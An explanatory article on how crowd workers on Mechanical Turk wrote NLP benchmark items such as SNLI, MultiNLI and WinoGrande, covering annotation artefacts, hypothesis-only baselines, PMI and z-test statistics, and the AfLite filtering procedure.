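# Crowdsourcing benchmark items on Mechanical Turk: how priming, constraints and validation shape dataset artefacts

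## What is a crowd-written test item, and how was one made on Mechanical Turk?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare AI models. Each question, together with its answer options or label, is a test item. For many of the best-known language model benchmarks, researchers paid members of the public to write the items online, a sentence or two at a time. These people are called writers, and people who answer or judge someone else's items are called validators. Much of this work took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small jobs.

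Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, according to the banner on Amazon's *FAQs*, and shut the service permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The company gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), though AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple data tasks that people once did.

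Researchers still use the benchmarks, which have outlasted the marketplace. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks that they describe as widely used. One was WinoGrande, which workers on Mechanical Turk wrote. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. Developers also report WinoGrande scores for new models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives a score of 85.7 for the 7-billion-parameter base model and scores from 76.4 to 89.4 for eleven other models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives 91.4% on 1,267 WinoGrande items. The way workers wrote the items in 2019 or earlier therefore still affects what a score from 2026 means.

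### How the marketplace worked

Mechanical Turk began inside Amazon as a way to distribute work that people found easy and computers found hard. Jeff Bezos then decided to sell it to other companies as a service, according to IEEE Spectrum. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden inside.

On Mechanical Turk, a customer who posted work was called a requester. Requesters divided large projects into Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, each a self-contained job that a worker could finish in a web browser. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a project to sort 10,000 images became 10,000 HITs, which hundreds of people could work on at once. A requester could also have several workers do the same HIT, then compare their answers. Each worker's copy of the HIT was called an assignment.

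The requester set the reward for each assignment. Amazon's *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20% on top, and a further 20% for HITs with ten or more assignments, so a ten-cent reward cost the requester twelve or fourteen cents. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject a submitted assignment, and Amazon released the reward only on approval. Requesters could add a bonus for good work. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had signed up as workers at one time. Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, calls the work typically underpaid. Because requesters paid by the task, a worker who wrote an acceptable sentence in twenty seconds earned the same as one who spent three minutes on it.

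Requesters chose their workers through qualifications, conditions that a worker had to meet before accepting a HIT. The record they used most often was the approval rate, the percentage of a worker's past assignments that requesters had approved. Amazon's guide gives the example of requiring a rate of 95% or more. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* page, the rate stayed at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments, because one early rejection would otherwise have moved it by many points. Beginners therefore passed a 95% filter, so a requester who wanted experienced workers also had to set a minimum number of approved HITs.

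Requesters could also filter by the location that workers had given, or by "Masters" status, which Amazon used statistical models to award to high performers. By 2023 Amazon no longer offered that status to new workers, so a Masters-only task excluded everyone who had joined after 2019, as workers pointed out in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023). Requesters could also create their own qualification, based on an entrance test or a trial batch with known answers. Amazon's *Tutorial* sets the passing score for such a batch at 80% correct. Requesters who needed writers could use all these filters, but a record of approved image labels is weak evidence that somebody can write a good test question.

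### Labelling a text and writing one

Most HITs asked workers to judge something that already existed, such as whether a photo contains a car or whether a review is favourable. In *Crowdsourcing Beyond Annotation*, a tutorial for researchers who build datasets, Suhr, Vania and colleagues (2021) focus instead on tasks that ask workers to write original text or do other relatively unconstrained work. They observe that researchers rarely discuss the details of these protocols, even though they are critical to the result.

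Quality control is harder for writing than for labelling. The requester can count votes when five workers label the same photo, but five workers answering the same writing prompt will produce five different sentences, which may all be acceptable. Somebody has to read and check them in a separate round.

The order of text and label also changes. A film review was written before a worker labelled it as favourable, so the label did not influence the wording. In the writing tasks behind many benchmarks, the requester named the label first and the writer produced a sentence to fit it. Any habits writers had when writing for a particular label therefore appear in the data alongside that label.

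### One caption, three items

The standard example of such a task is natural language inference (NLI). Each NLI item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to judge whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or leaves the matter open (neutral).

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used Mechanical Turk to build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which they describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers contributed to its 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises were photo captions from an existing collection, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

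The writer saw this caption but never the photo. Using the caption and general knowledge, the writer had to supply three alternative captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Bowman and colleagues illustrated each request with a sample answer, always for the same caption about two dogs running through a field. The form had three text boxes below the instructions, one per label, along with an optional fourth for reporting problems and a link to a page of frequently asked questions. The researchers set no minimum length, but on that page they forbade tricks such as reusing one sentence for many captions.

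Bowman and colleagues asked for captions of a single photo to give writers a reason to assume that all the sentences described the same scene. Otherwise, it could be unclear whether two sentences contradicted each other. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" are contradictory if they describe the same sinking, but compatible if they describe two. Assuming a single scene settled most such cases.

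*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) prints the three hypotheses for the bamboo caption. The entailment is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which follows because the caption mentions one woman and two men. The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family"; the caption does not mention her motive. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", which cannot be true if she is selling them. One caption produced three test items, one for each label. This kept the labels balanced across the corpus, so blind guessing is right about one time in three.

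Bowman and colleagues then validated about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the test set. They showed each of these pairs to four more workers, who chose a label without knowing the writer's. Any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's, became the official, or "gold", label. Some items passed narrowly. One writer paired the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", and meant it as neutral, since the costume could be anything. Two validators agreed, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so neutral became the gold label with three of the five votes.

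Of all the validated pairs, 58% had five matching votes. In 6.8% the validators outvoted the writer. In 2% no label reached three votes, and the researchers left these pairs out of their experiments. Bowman and colleagues also found validators guessing at random in an early batch, although they had already filtered workers strictly by approval rate. Afterwards they admitted only about 30 trusted workers.

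Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same protocol to build MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs. They replaced the captions with sentences from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, and adapted the wording of the prompt to match. They hired 387 workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. To keep validators attentive, they labelled 1% of the validation items themselves and paid a $1 bonus for each matching label. Agreement was almost the same as in SNLI, with all five votes matching on 58.2% of pairs. SNLI is still used, for example in the 2026 paper *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, which reports accuracy on it.

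### Artefacts and partial-input baselines

A validator who reads the bamboo contradiction will rightly approve it, because the label is correct. But the sentence contains the word "not", and if writers often use "not" when asked for a false caption, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, without using the premise. Such a pattern is an artefact, because it reveals the right answer but has nothing to do with the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts do not make any single item wrong. The problem is in the mix of items, and validation misses it because a validator judges one pair at a time, while the pattern shows only across thousands.

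The usual detector is a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the recipe:

1. Choose which part of the item to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training items.
4. Score it on the shortened test items.

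For NLI, the researcher normally gives the classifier the hypothesis without the premise. Nobody can properly judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis without seeing the premise, so a classifier that doesn't exploit clues in the hypothesis should score about one in three. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which was simple even for 2018, reached 67% on SNLI.

Such a score measures a property of the dataset, not whether a model that sees the whole item relies on the same cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) treats that as a separate question.

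A low score from a model that sees only one of the two sentences does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting code words in SNLI, one in each premise and one in each hypothesis. Premise word A with hypothesis word B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral; the other code words followed the same scheme. No code word reveals the label on its own, so a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance on the planted code, while a model that sees both can get every answer from the code words without understanding English.

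High scores have become harder to interpret with recent models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines how language models that reason before answering perform when they see only the answer options of a multiple-choice item. Some of their success comes from shallow cues, but some comes from inferring the missing question and then solving it, which is not really cheating. This doubt does not apply to the 67%, because Gururangan and colleagues' classifier used only the words and word pairs in a hypothesis and could not reconstruct a premise.

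### Measuring one word's link to a label

A partial-input baseline shows that something gives answers away, but not what. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each word *w* and label *c*:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / ( p(w) p(c) ) ]

p(w, c) is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and carry the label, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(c) is the share that carry the label. If the word and label were independent, p(w, c) would equal p(w) times p(c), so the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. The PMI is positive when the two occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative when they occur together less often.

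Suppose there are 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label. Twenty contain "not", and 15 of those are contradictions. Then p(w, c) is 15/300, p(w) is 20/300 and p(c) is 100/300. By chance, we would expect 6.67 of the twenty to be contradictions. The actual count is 2.25 times that, and the base-2 logarithm of 2.25 is about 1.17. With three equally common labels, the maximum is 1.58, which a word reaches if it occurs under only one label.

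That maximum is also a weakness of the measure, because a word that occurs only once in the corpus, in a contradiction, reaches it automatically. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. In a corpus a thousand times larger than the example, with "not" in 20,000 hypotheses, this lowers the PMI of "not" only from 1.17 to 1.16, but it lowers the PMI of the word that occurs once from 1.58 to about 0.01.

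The same information can be written as a conditional probability, the chance of a label given a word, which is 75% for "not" in the example. Poliak and colleagues used this measure in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and called strongly skewed words "give-aways".

A word can have a high PMI and still reveal few of the test's answers. Suppose that of the five other hypotheses with "not", four are neutral and one is an entailment. A model that uses only this cue would answer "contradiction" for the twenty hypotheses with "not" and get 15 right. For the remaining 280, it does best by always answering "entailment", which is right 99 times. Its total is 114 out of 300, or 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. Reaching 67% takes many such cues. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the words most strongly associated with a label were not very frequent in the NLI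 corpora, which they took as a sign that writers had used many different shortcuts.

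## How do crowd-written items come to give away their answers?

SNLI writers were paid by the task, so they had a reason to find tricks that worked on almost any caption. One was to write a false caption saying that the people were sleeping, which contradicts any photo of people running, cooking or playing football. Writers could not reuse a sentence, but they could reuse an idea with new nouns. When enough writers do this, "sleeping" becomes a sign of contradiction across the dataset, even if every label is correct.

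Gururangan and colleagues offer this account, inferred from the finished sentences, as a possible explanation for the artefacts they found. It is plausible mainly because the words most strongly linked to each label are the ones such tricks would produce.

### Tricks for each label

The easiest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to drop detail from the premise. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI are especially likely to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which can replace "dog", "guitar" and "beach". "Some" or "at least" replaces an exact number, and "person" replaces "man" or "woman". Some writers seem to have just deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

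For neutral hypotheses, writers added something the caption leaves open. This could be an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", a superlative such as "favorite", or a reason or purpose, so "because" is a cue for neutral. Additions make sentences longer, so length is a cue too. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

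Writers often used negating words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" to create contradictions. Other words contradict a typical photo caption without negating anything. "Sleeping" rules out any activity, "naked" rules out any description of clothing, and "cat" is probably common because so many of the captions were about dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the sample answers in the instructions.

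Poliak and colleagues report the same tricks in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction. Of the ten words they list for the contradiction label, three are forms of "sleep" and four express absence ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty"). They note that the task gave writers no guidance or incentive to find less obvious contradictions.

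If writing to a label causes the problem, datasets made in other ways should have less of it. Poliak and colleagues compared a hypothesis-only classifier with a baseline that always gives the most common label on ten NLI datasets. In only two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, had writers composed hypotheses to fit a label. The classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for the baseline, and 55.5% on MultiNLI, against 35.5%. In five other datasets, people had only judged existing sentence pairs. The classifier did no better than the baseline on three of these and beat it by five to seven points on the other two.

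The remaining three datasets were automatic conversions of older ones. One of them, about the roles that people and things play in events, doesn't fit the pattern: the classifier reached 86.6%, against 65.4% for the baseline. Many of this dataset's hypotheses are true or false whatever the premise says, because experts, for example, are sentient and campaigns are not. A classifier can label such hypotheses using facts about the world rather than writers' habits. Poliak and colleagues therefore saw no general trend by method of construction. The comparison is still consistent with the explanation that writers' tricks give away answers, but it includes only two datasets with hypotheses written to order, and both used the same protocol.

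Varied source material seems to reduce artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier reached 67% on SNLI but only 52% to 54% on MultiNLI, where tricks that suit photo captions are less useful. Those scores are still well above the MultiNLI baseline of about 35%.

### Stereotypes as a quick source of detail

A writer who needs a sentence that might be true can also fall back on a stereotype. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for this in SNLI by computing PMI between premise words and hypothesis words, to see what writers added when a caption mentioned women, for example. Among neutral hypotheses, the words most strongly linked to "women" included "actresses", "gossip" and "husbands". For "men" they included "lumberjacks", "supervisors" and "engineers".

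Gender stereotypes appeared under all three labels but seemed strongest under neutral. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking writers for something that merely "might be true" encourages stereotyping. For contradictions, when a caption gave a person's race or nationality, writers often just swapped it for another. Some sentences were openly hostile. For a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat, one writer's false caption put a Black man in jail.

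### Style gives away the label too

Writers can reveal a label without using an obvious word such as "nobody". The evidence comes from the Story Cloze task, in which a model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the stories. Other workers read the first four sentences and wrote a right ending and a wrong one. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

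The designers tried to prevent shortcuts. The same person wrote both endings for a story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Both endings had to be realistic when read on their own, and validators rated the completed stories. Nine simple baselines scored close to chance.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to tell right story endings from wrong ones without using the stories themselves. It used sentence length, four-character strings, and short word sequences in which they had replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech. Given a single ending, it was right 64.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Choosing between the two endings of a story, it was right 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time.

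Wrong endings were slightly shorter on average, had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", and more often began with a name. Schwartz and colleagues point out that some of these features also mark deceptive writing. They suggest that inventing a wrong ending puts the writer in a different state of mind, but this remains a hypothesis. There is more direct evidence that the assignment affects style, because the classifier could also separate the original endings from right endings added by other workers, with 68.5% accuracy. Both kinds of ending are sensible, but the added ones were written for somebody else's story.

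The method scored 53.2%, close to chance, on COPA, a commonsense test whose writers had to be brief and avoid names and slang. The instructions may partly explain the low score, but COPA also has only 1,000 items, which gave the classifier less to learn from.

### One writer's habits

If a few people write most of a dataset, a pattern can give away answers even when few writers share it. Suppose one prolific writer usually makes the right option the most specific one. A model that can recognise this writer's questions can then often answer them by picking the most specific option.

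In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this on MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They used BERT, a Google language model that was strong then but is now obsolete. OpenBookQA's workers wrote science questions from given facts, while CommonsenseQA's had to connect two everyday concepts. One of OpenBookQA's 84 writers produced 24% of its items.

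Giving a model the writer's identity as an extra input with each item raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. A model in normal use does not receive the writer's name, so BERT was then trained to identify the five most productive writers from the text alone. It did this well for CommonsenseQA and badly for MultiNLI.

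Geva and colleagues' last experiment has the clearest consequences for benchmarks. They trained BERT on some writers' items, tested it on other writers' items, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. For OpenBookQA, they held out five different groups of five occasional writers, and accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points. For CommonsenseQA, the changes ranged from a 9.5-point loss to a 6.5-point gain and varied greatly between repeated runs. For MultiNLI, no loss exceeded five points.

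Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers had simply written harder questions. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's items into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be surprising if those items were inherently difficult. It hardly changed for MultiNLI, which has far more items and spreads them more evenly over 380 writers. They recommend that different people write the training and test sets. Otherwise, a test score can partly reflect familiarity with the writers.

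### What a partial-input score can prove

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models given the whole item use such cues. They split the SNLI test set into "Easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "Hard" items, which it had mislabelled. They then tested three leading models of the time on the complete items. The best scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on artefacts.

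The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, because the Hard items may also be difficult for other reasons. The 72.7% accuracy, more than twice chance, also shows that the model used more than the hypothesis, because cues in the hypothesis had misled the simple classifier on these items.

A better test is to change the cue and check whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for AI judges that have to find the error in a record of another AI system's work. It moves a cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. For NLI, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* credits Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) with proposing altered items to test whether models ignore the premise.

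Even such tests can mislead if the new items differ in other ways. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, examined the known shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on MultiNLI and tested it on items with high word overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2% on a challenge set built to expose the shortcut and 93.6% on similar items from MultiNLI. The challenge set also used grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, including passive sentences, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to word overlap.

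Artefacts that depend on both parts of an item, like the code words that Feng and colleagues planted, also occur in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". No person could judge the pair from that, but SNLI captions ending in "camera" often describe somebody smiling at it. Adding the noun changed the classifier's answer from entailment to the correct one, contradiction.

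### Is every link between a word and a label an artefact?

A correlation between "cat" and the contradiction label is clearly an artefact. "Not" is a harder case, because negation changes what a sentence means. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict rule that avoids deciding case by case. It treats any correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task as spurious, so with three labels, each word should occur equally often under each.

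They argue that meaning comes from combining words. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a reader who knows English also understands "not amazing" and sarcasm. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it in praise without learning to understand reviews.

Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how people break the rule. Suppose half of 100 possible reviews containing the word "amazing" are favourable. If people reject half of the unfavourable ones because they sound odd, 50 favourable and 25 unfavourable reviews remain, so two thirds are now favourable. In general, if people reject unfavourable reviews with probability *r*, the favourable share becomes 1/(2 − *r*). Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring that share back to one half.

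Collecting more data does make the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure it with a standard test statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, p₀ is the share expected by chance (one third in SNLI), and *n* is the number of occurrences. They tested 28,000 words and set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5, to allow for so many comparisons. A word that occurs 100 times crosses the threshold if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 20,000 times crosses it at about 35%.

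PMI would rank that second word near the bottom because it ignores how much evidence there is. The new test therefore flagged far more words in SNLI, including "for" and "to" under neutral and "there" and "near" under entailment. To see whether such weak links affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an SNLI-trained ALBERT model, a smaller relative of BERT. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points on average, compared with words that had little or no such link. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences could differ.

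Under their model, hiring more writers also solves only part of the problem. Habits that differ between writers will tend to cancel out in a large group, but habits that come from shared instructions, common usage or widespread prejudice will remain.

Critics accept the statistics but dispute the definition. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Researchers should remove only the correlation with "pizza", because that word predicts the label without affecting it. Telling the two cases apart takes knowledge of the task, because word counts cannot separate them. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that words become completely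 uninformative only if negated and plain sentences are perfectly balanced under every label. Natural text will almost never meet that condition, even when nobody is biased.

Joshi and colleagues make a related point about negation, using the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", nobody can tell whether the sentences conflict. The word is necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, and even an ideal model has to use it. They add that the link between negation and contradiction in NLI datasets is partly genuine and partly due to writers' tendency to use negation.

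The objection most relevant to commonsense tests comes from Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They first show that balancing single words is not enough. For example, if the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative, every word occurs once under each label. A model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but longer combinations would then need balancing too, and eventually the model would have nothing left to learn.

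They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model with common sense should predict this unless the context suggests otherwise. Balancing happy and unhappy recipients in a dataset would remove knowledge that a commonsense benchmark is supposed to test.

These objections make the strict rule unsuitable as a definition of an artefact, but researchers can still use the statistical test to find words worth checking, such as "cat" and "not". They then have to decide that "cat" should not predict contradiction, and that "not" is a legitimate cue but too common under one label.

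### Models that have not trained on the benchmark

The classifiers described so far learned their cues from thousands of items in the same dataset. Developers now usually give a language model a few examples or none. The model has no obvious way to learn that "cat" suggests contradiction unless its training text happened to include the dataset, so artefacts might seem harmless.

Tests that show a model only the answer options suggest that the options can give away the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models between 5 and 25 examples, then had them answer items from three four-option benchmarks without seeing the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where a model picks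 the most plausible continuation of a text. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which may have left a difference in style.

Memorised answers did not seem to explain the models' performance. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger showed models the question but left the options blank, or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. The models scored about as well as the baseline. On the two exam-based benchmarks, models also did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they were probably comparing options. They could sometimes work out the question too. Among 43 items where Llama 2 invented an answerable question and then chose the right option, 42% of the invented questions matched the original in meaning.

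Those four models are far out of date, but stronger ones can still do this. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports that all 12 models it tested in 2025 scored above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% from the options alone on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some written reasoning relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. But when models tried to guess the missing ARC question, they recovered its meaning in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. This is only suggestive, because written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

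The problem extends beyond text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on a ten-option benchmark of questions about images without seeing the image or the question, but notes that a model does not necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see both.

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions or partly machine-written items, so we can learn little from it about crowd-written ones in particular. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 benchmarks, including five that crowd workers wrote, such as OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It tried to separate harmful shortcuts from cases where a model successfully guesses the question from the options. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) saw only the options and had to choose an answer and guess the question. The audit flagged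 an item only if the models chose the right answer and the guessed question did not match the real one. In one benchmark it flagged 21% of items. This figure is approximate, because the automatic judge that compared the questions agreed with human judgments 82% of the time.

A writer can sometimes remove such a cue by changing one option. An ARC item asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. *Test-Time Reasoners* replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

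## How did WinoGrande tell its writers to avoid word association, and did it work?

Replacing a car engine with a gas stove removed a cue from one item, and WinoGrande tried to keep such cues out of tens of thousands. It told writers to avoid word association, asked validators to reject items that contained it, and then used an algorithm called AfLite to delete items whose answers simple classifiers could still predict. Its format came from a much smaller test written by experts.

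### Twin pairs and word association

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. It has 273 questions, each about a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things. The best-known pair is:

- "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large."
- "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small."

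"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A reader can't work this out from grammar alone, because the sentences differ only in their last word. The reader also has to know that an object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container. The sentences are a twin pair, which means that they are nearly identical but a small change of wording reverses the right answer.

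Pairing defeats some shortcuts, because a model that picks the trophy regardless of the last word will get one twin right and the other wrong. Word choice also matters. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so neither adjective alone suggests one over the other.

A model can sometimes answer a correctly formed pair of sentences by word association, a link between an answer option and the words near the pronoun. In a later dataset written by 30 undergraduates, one sentence is "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", and the other sentence in the pair ends in "meaty" instead. The word "predators" appears with lions far more often than with zebras in English texts, so a model can choose the lions without working out who ate whom.

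Covering the first half of the sentence exposes the word association. Anyone who reads only "because they are predators" will choose lions over zebras, whereas "because it's too large" gives no basis for choosing between a trophy and a suitcase.

By one count, 13.5% of the questions experts wrote for the Winograd Schema Challenge could still be answered by word association. By 2019, language models scored around 90% on a variant of the challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a larger and harder test, *WINOGRANDE*, to find out whether the models had acquired common sense or were using cues.

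### What the writers had to do

Each writer on Mechanical Turk received a random article from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and picked a word from it at random. Both twins had to contain this anchor word. It could not be a function word such as "the" or "it", and it did not have to be the word that changed between the twins.

Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two sentences in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words, so about six words could change in a twenty-word sentence. Only one word changes in the trophy pair. Social pairs described two people with contrasting feelings, attributes or roles, and physical pairs described two objects with different properties, uses or locations. The two people in a social pair had the same gender, so "he" or "she" could not reveal the answer. The instructions also told writers to avoid word association.

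Unlike that last rule, the anchor word was meant to make the twins more varied. Sakaguchi and colleagues thought that inventing twins from scratch was hard work, and that tired writers fell back on the same words and styles. They borrowed an idea from psychology, "creativity from constraints", which holds that suitable restrictions can help people come up with something new. A random topic might stop thousands of writers from repeating the same few situations, as SNLI's writers did when they kept mentioning sleeping people. But it doesn't prevent word association, because a writer whose anchor word is "hunting" can still write about lions and predators.

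A pair earned its writer $0.40. The researchers collected 77,000 questions, or about 38,000 pairs, which comes to roughly $15,000 before Amazon's fee.

### Three validators and three conditions

Three other workers then checked each question, for three cents apiece. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a question only if it met all of these conditions:

1. At least two of the three validators chose the right answer.
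2. The validators agreed that one option was clearly more plausible than the other.
3. Word association was not enough to answer it. The researchers' example of a failure is "because it was going so fast", with a race car and a school bus as the options.

About 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed. The researchers do not say how many of the other 24,000 failed each condition. The number that failed the third would have been the most direct measure of how well writers followed the rule against word association.

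Validators can spot a word association within a single item, such as "race car" with "fast", but not a pattern that appears only across the whole dataset. Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote AfLite to find such patterns.

### How AfLite deletes predictable items

AfLite works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. It checks whether a very simple classifier can predict the right option from those numbers. The procedure for WinoGrande was as follows:

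1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 items, including 1,000 for checking its progress, and then discard those items.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding.
3. Draw 10,000 items at random (*m* = 10,000). Train a linear classifier, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict from an embedding whether the first or the second option is right.
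4. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the items it did not train on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws until there are 64 classifiers (*n* = 64).
6. Give each item a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
7. Among the items that score at least 0.75 (the threshold, τ), delete the 500 with the highest scores (*k* = 500).
8. Return to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach the threshold or no more than 10,000 remain.

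In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 items, so about 50 of the 64 classifiers will not have trained on a given item. If 43 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, its score is 43/50, or 0.86. That is above the 0.75 threshold, so AfLite deletes the item if its score is among the 500 highest. Otherwise, the item stays and gets a new score in the next round. The new score may be lower because AfLite has deleted some of the items from which the classifiers learned the pattern.

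Scores become less reliable as the dataset shrinks. Once about 12,300 items remain, each classifier leaves out only 2,300 of them, so each item receives about 12 predictions instead of 50. One prediction then moves an item's score by about eight percentage points.

The filter ran for more than 60 rounds and kept 12,282 items, about a quarter of its input. Sakaguchi and colleagues split them into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They also released about 31,000 of the deleted items as extra training data.

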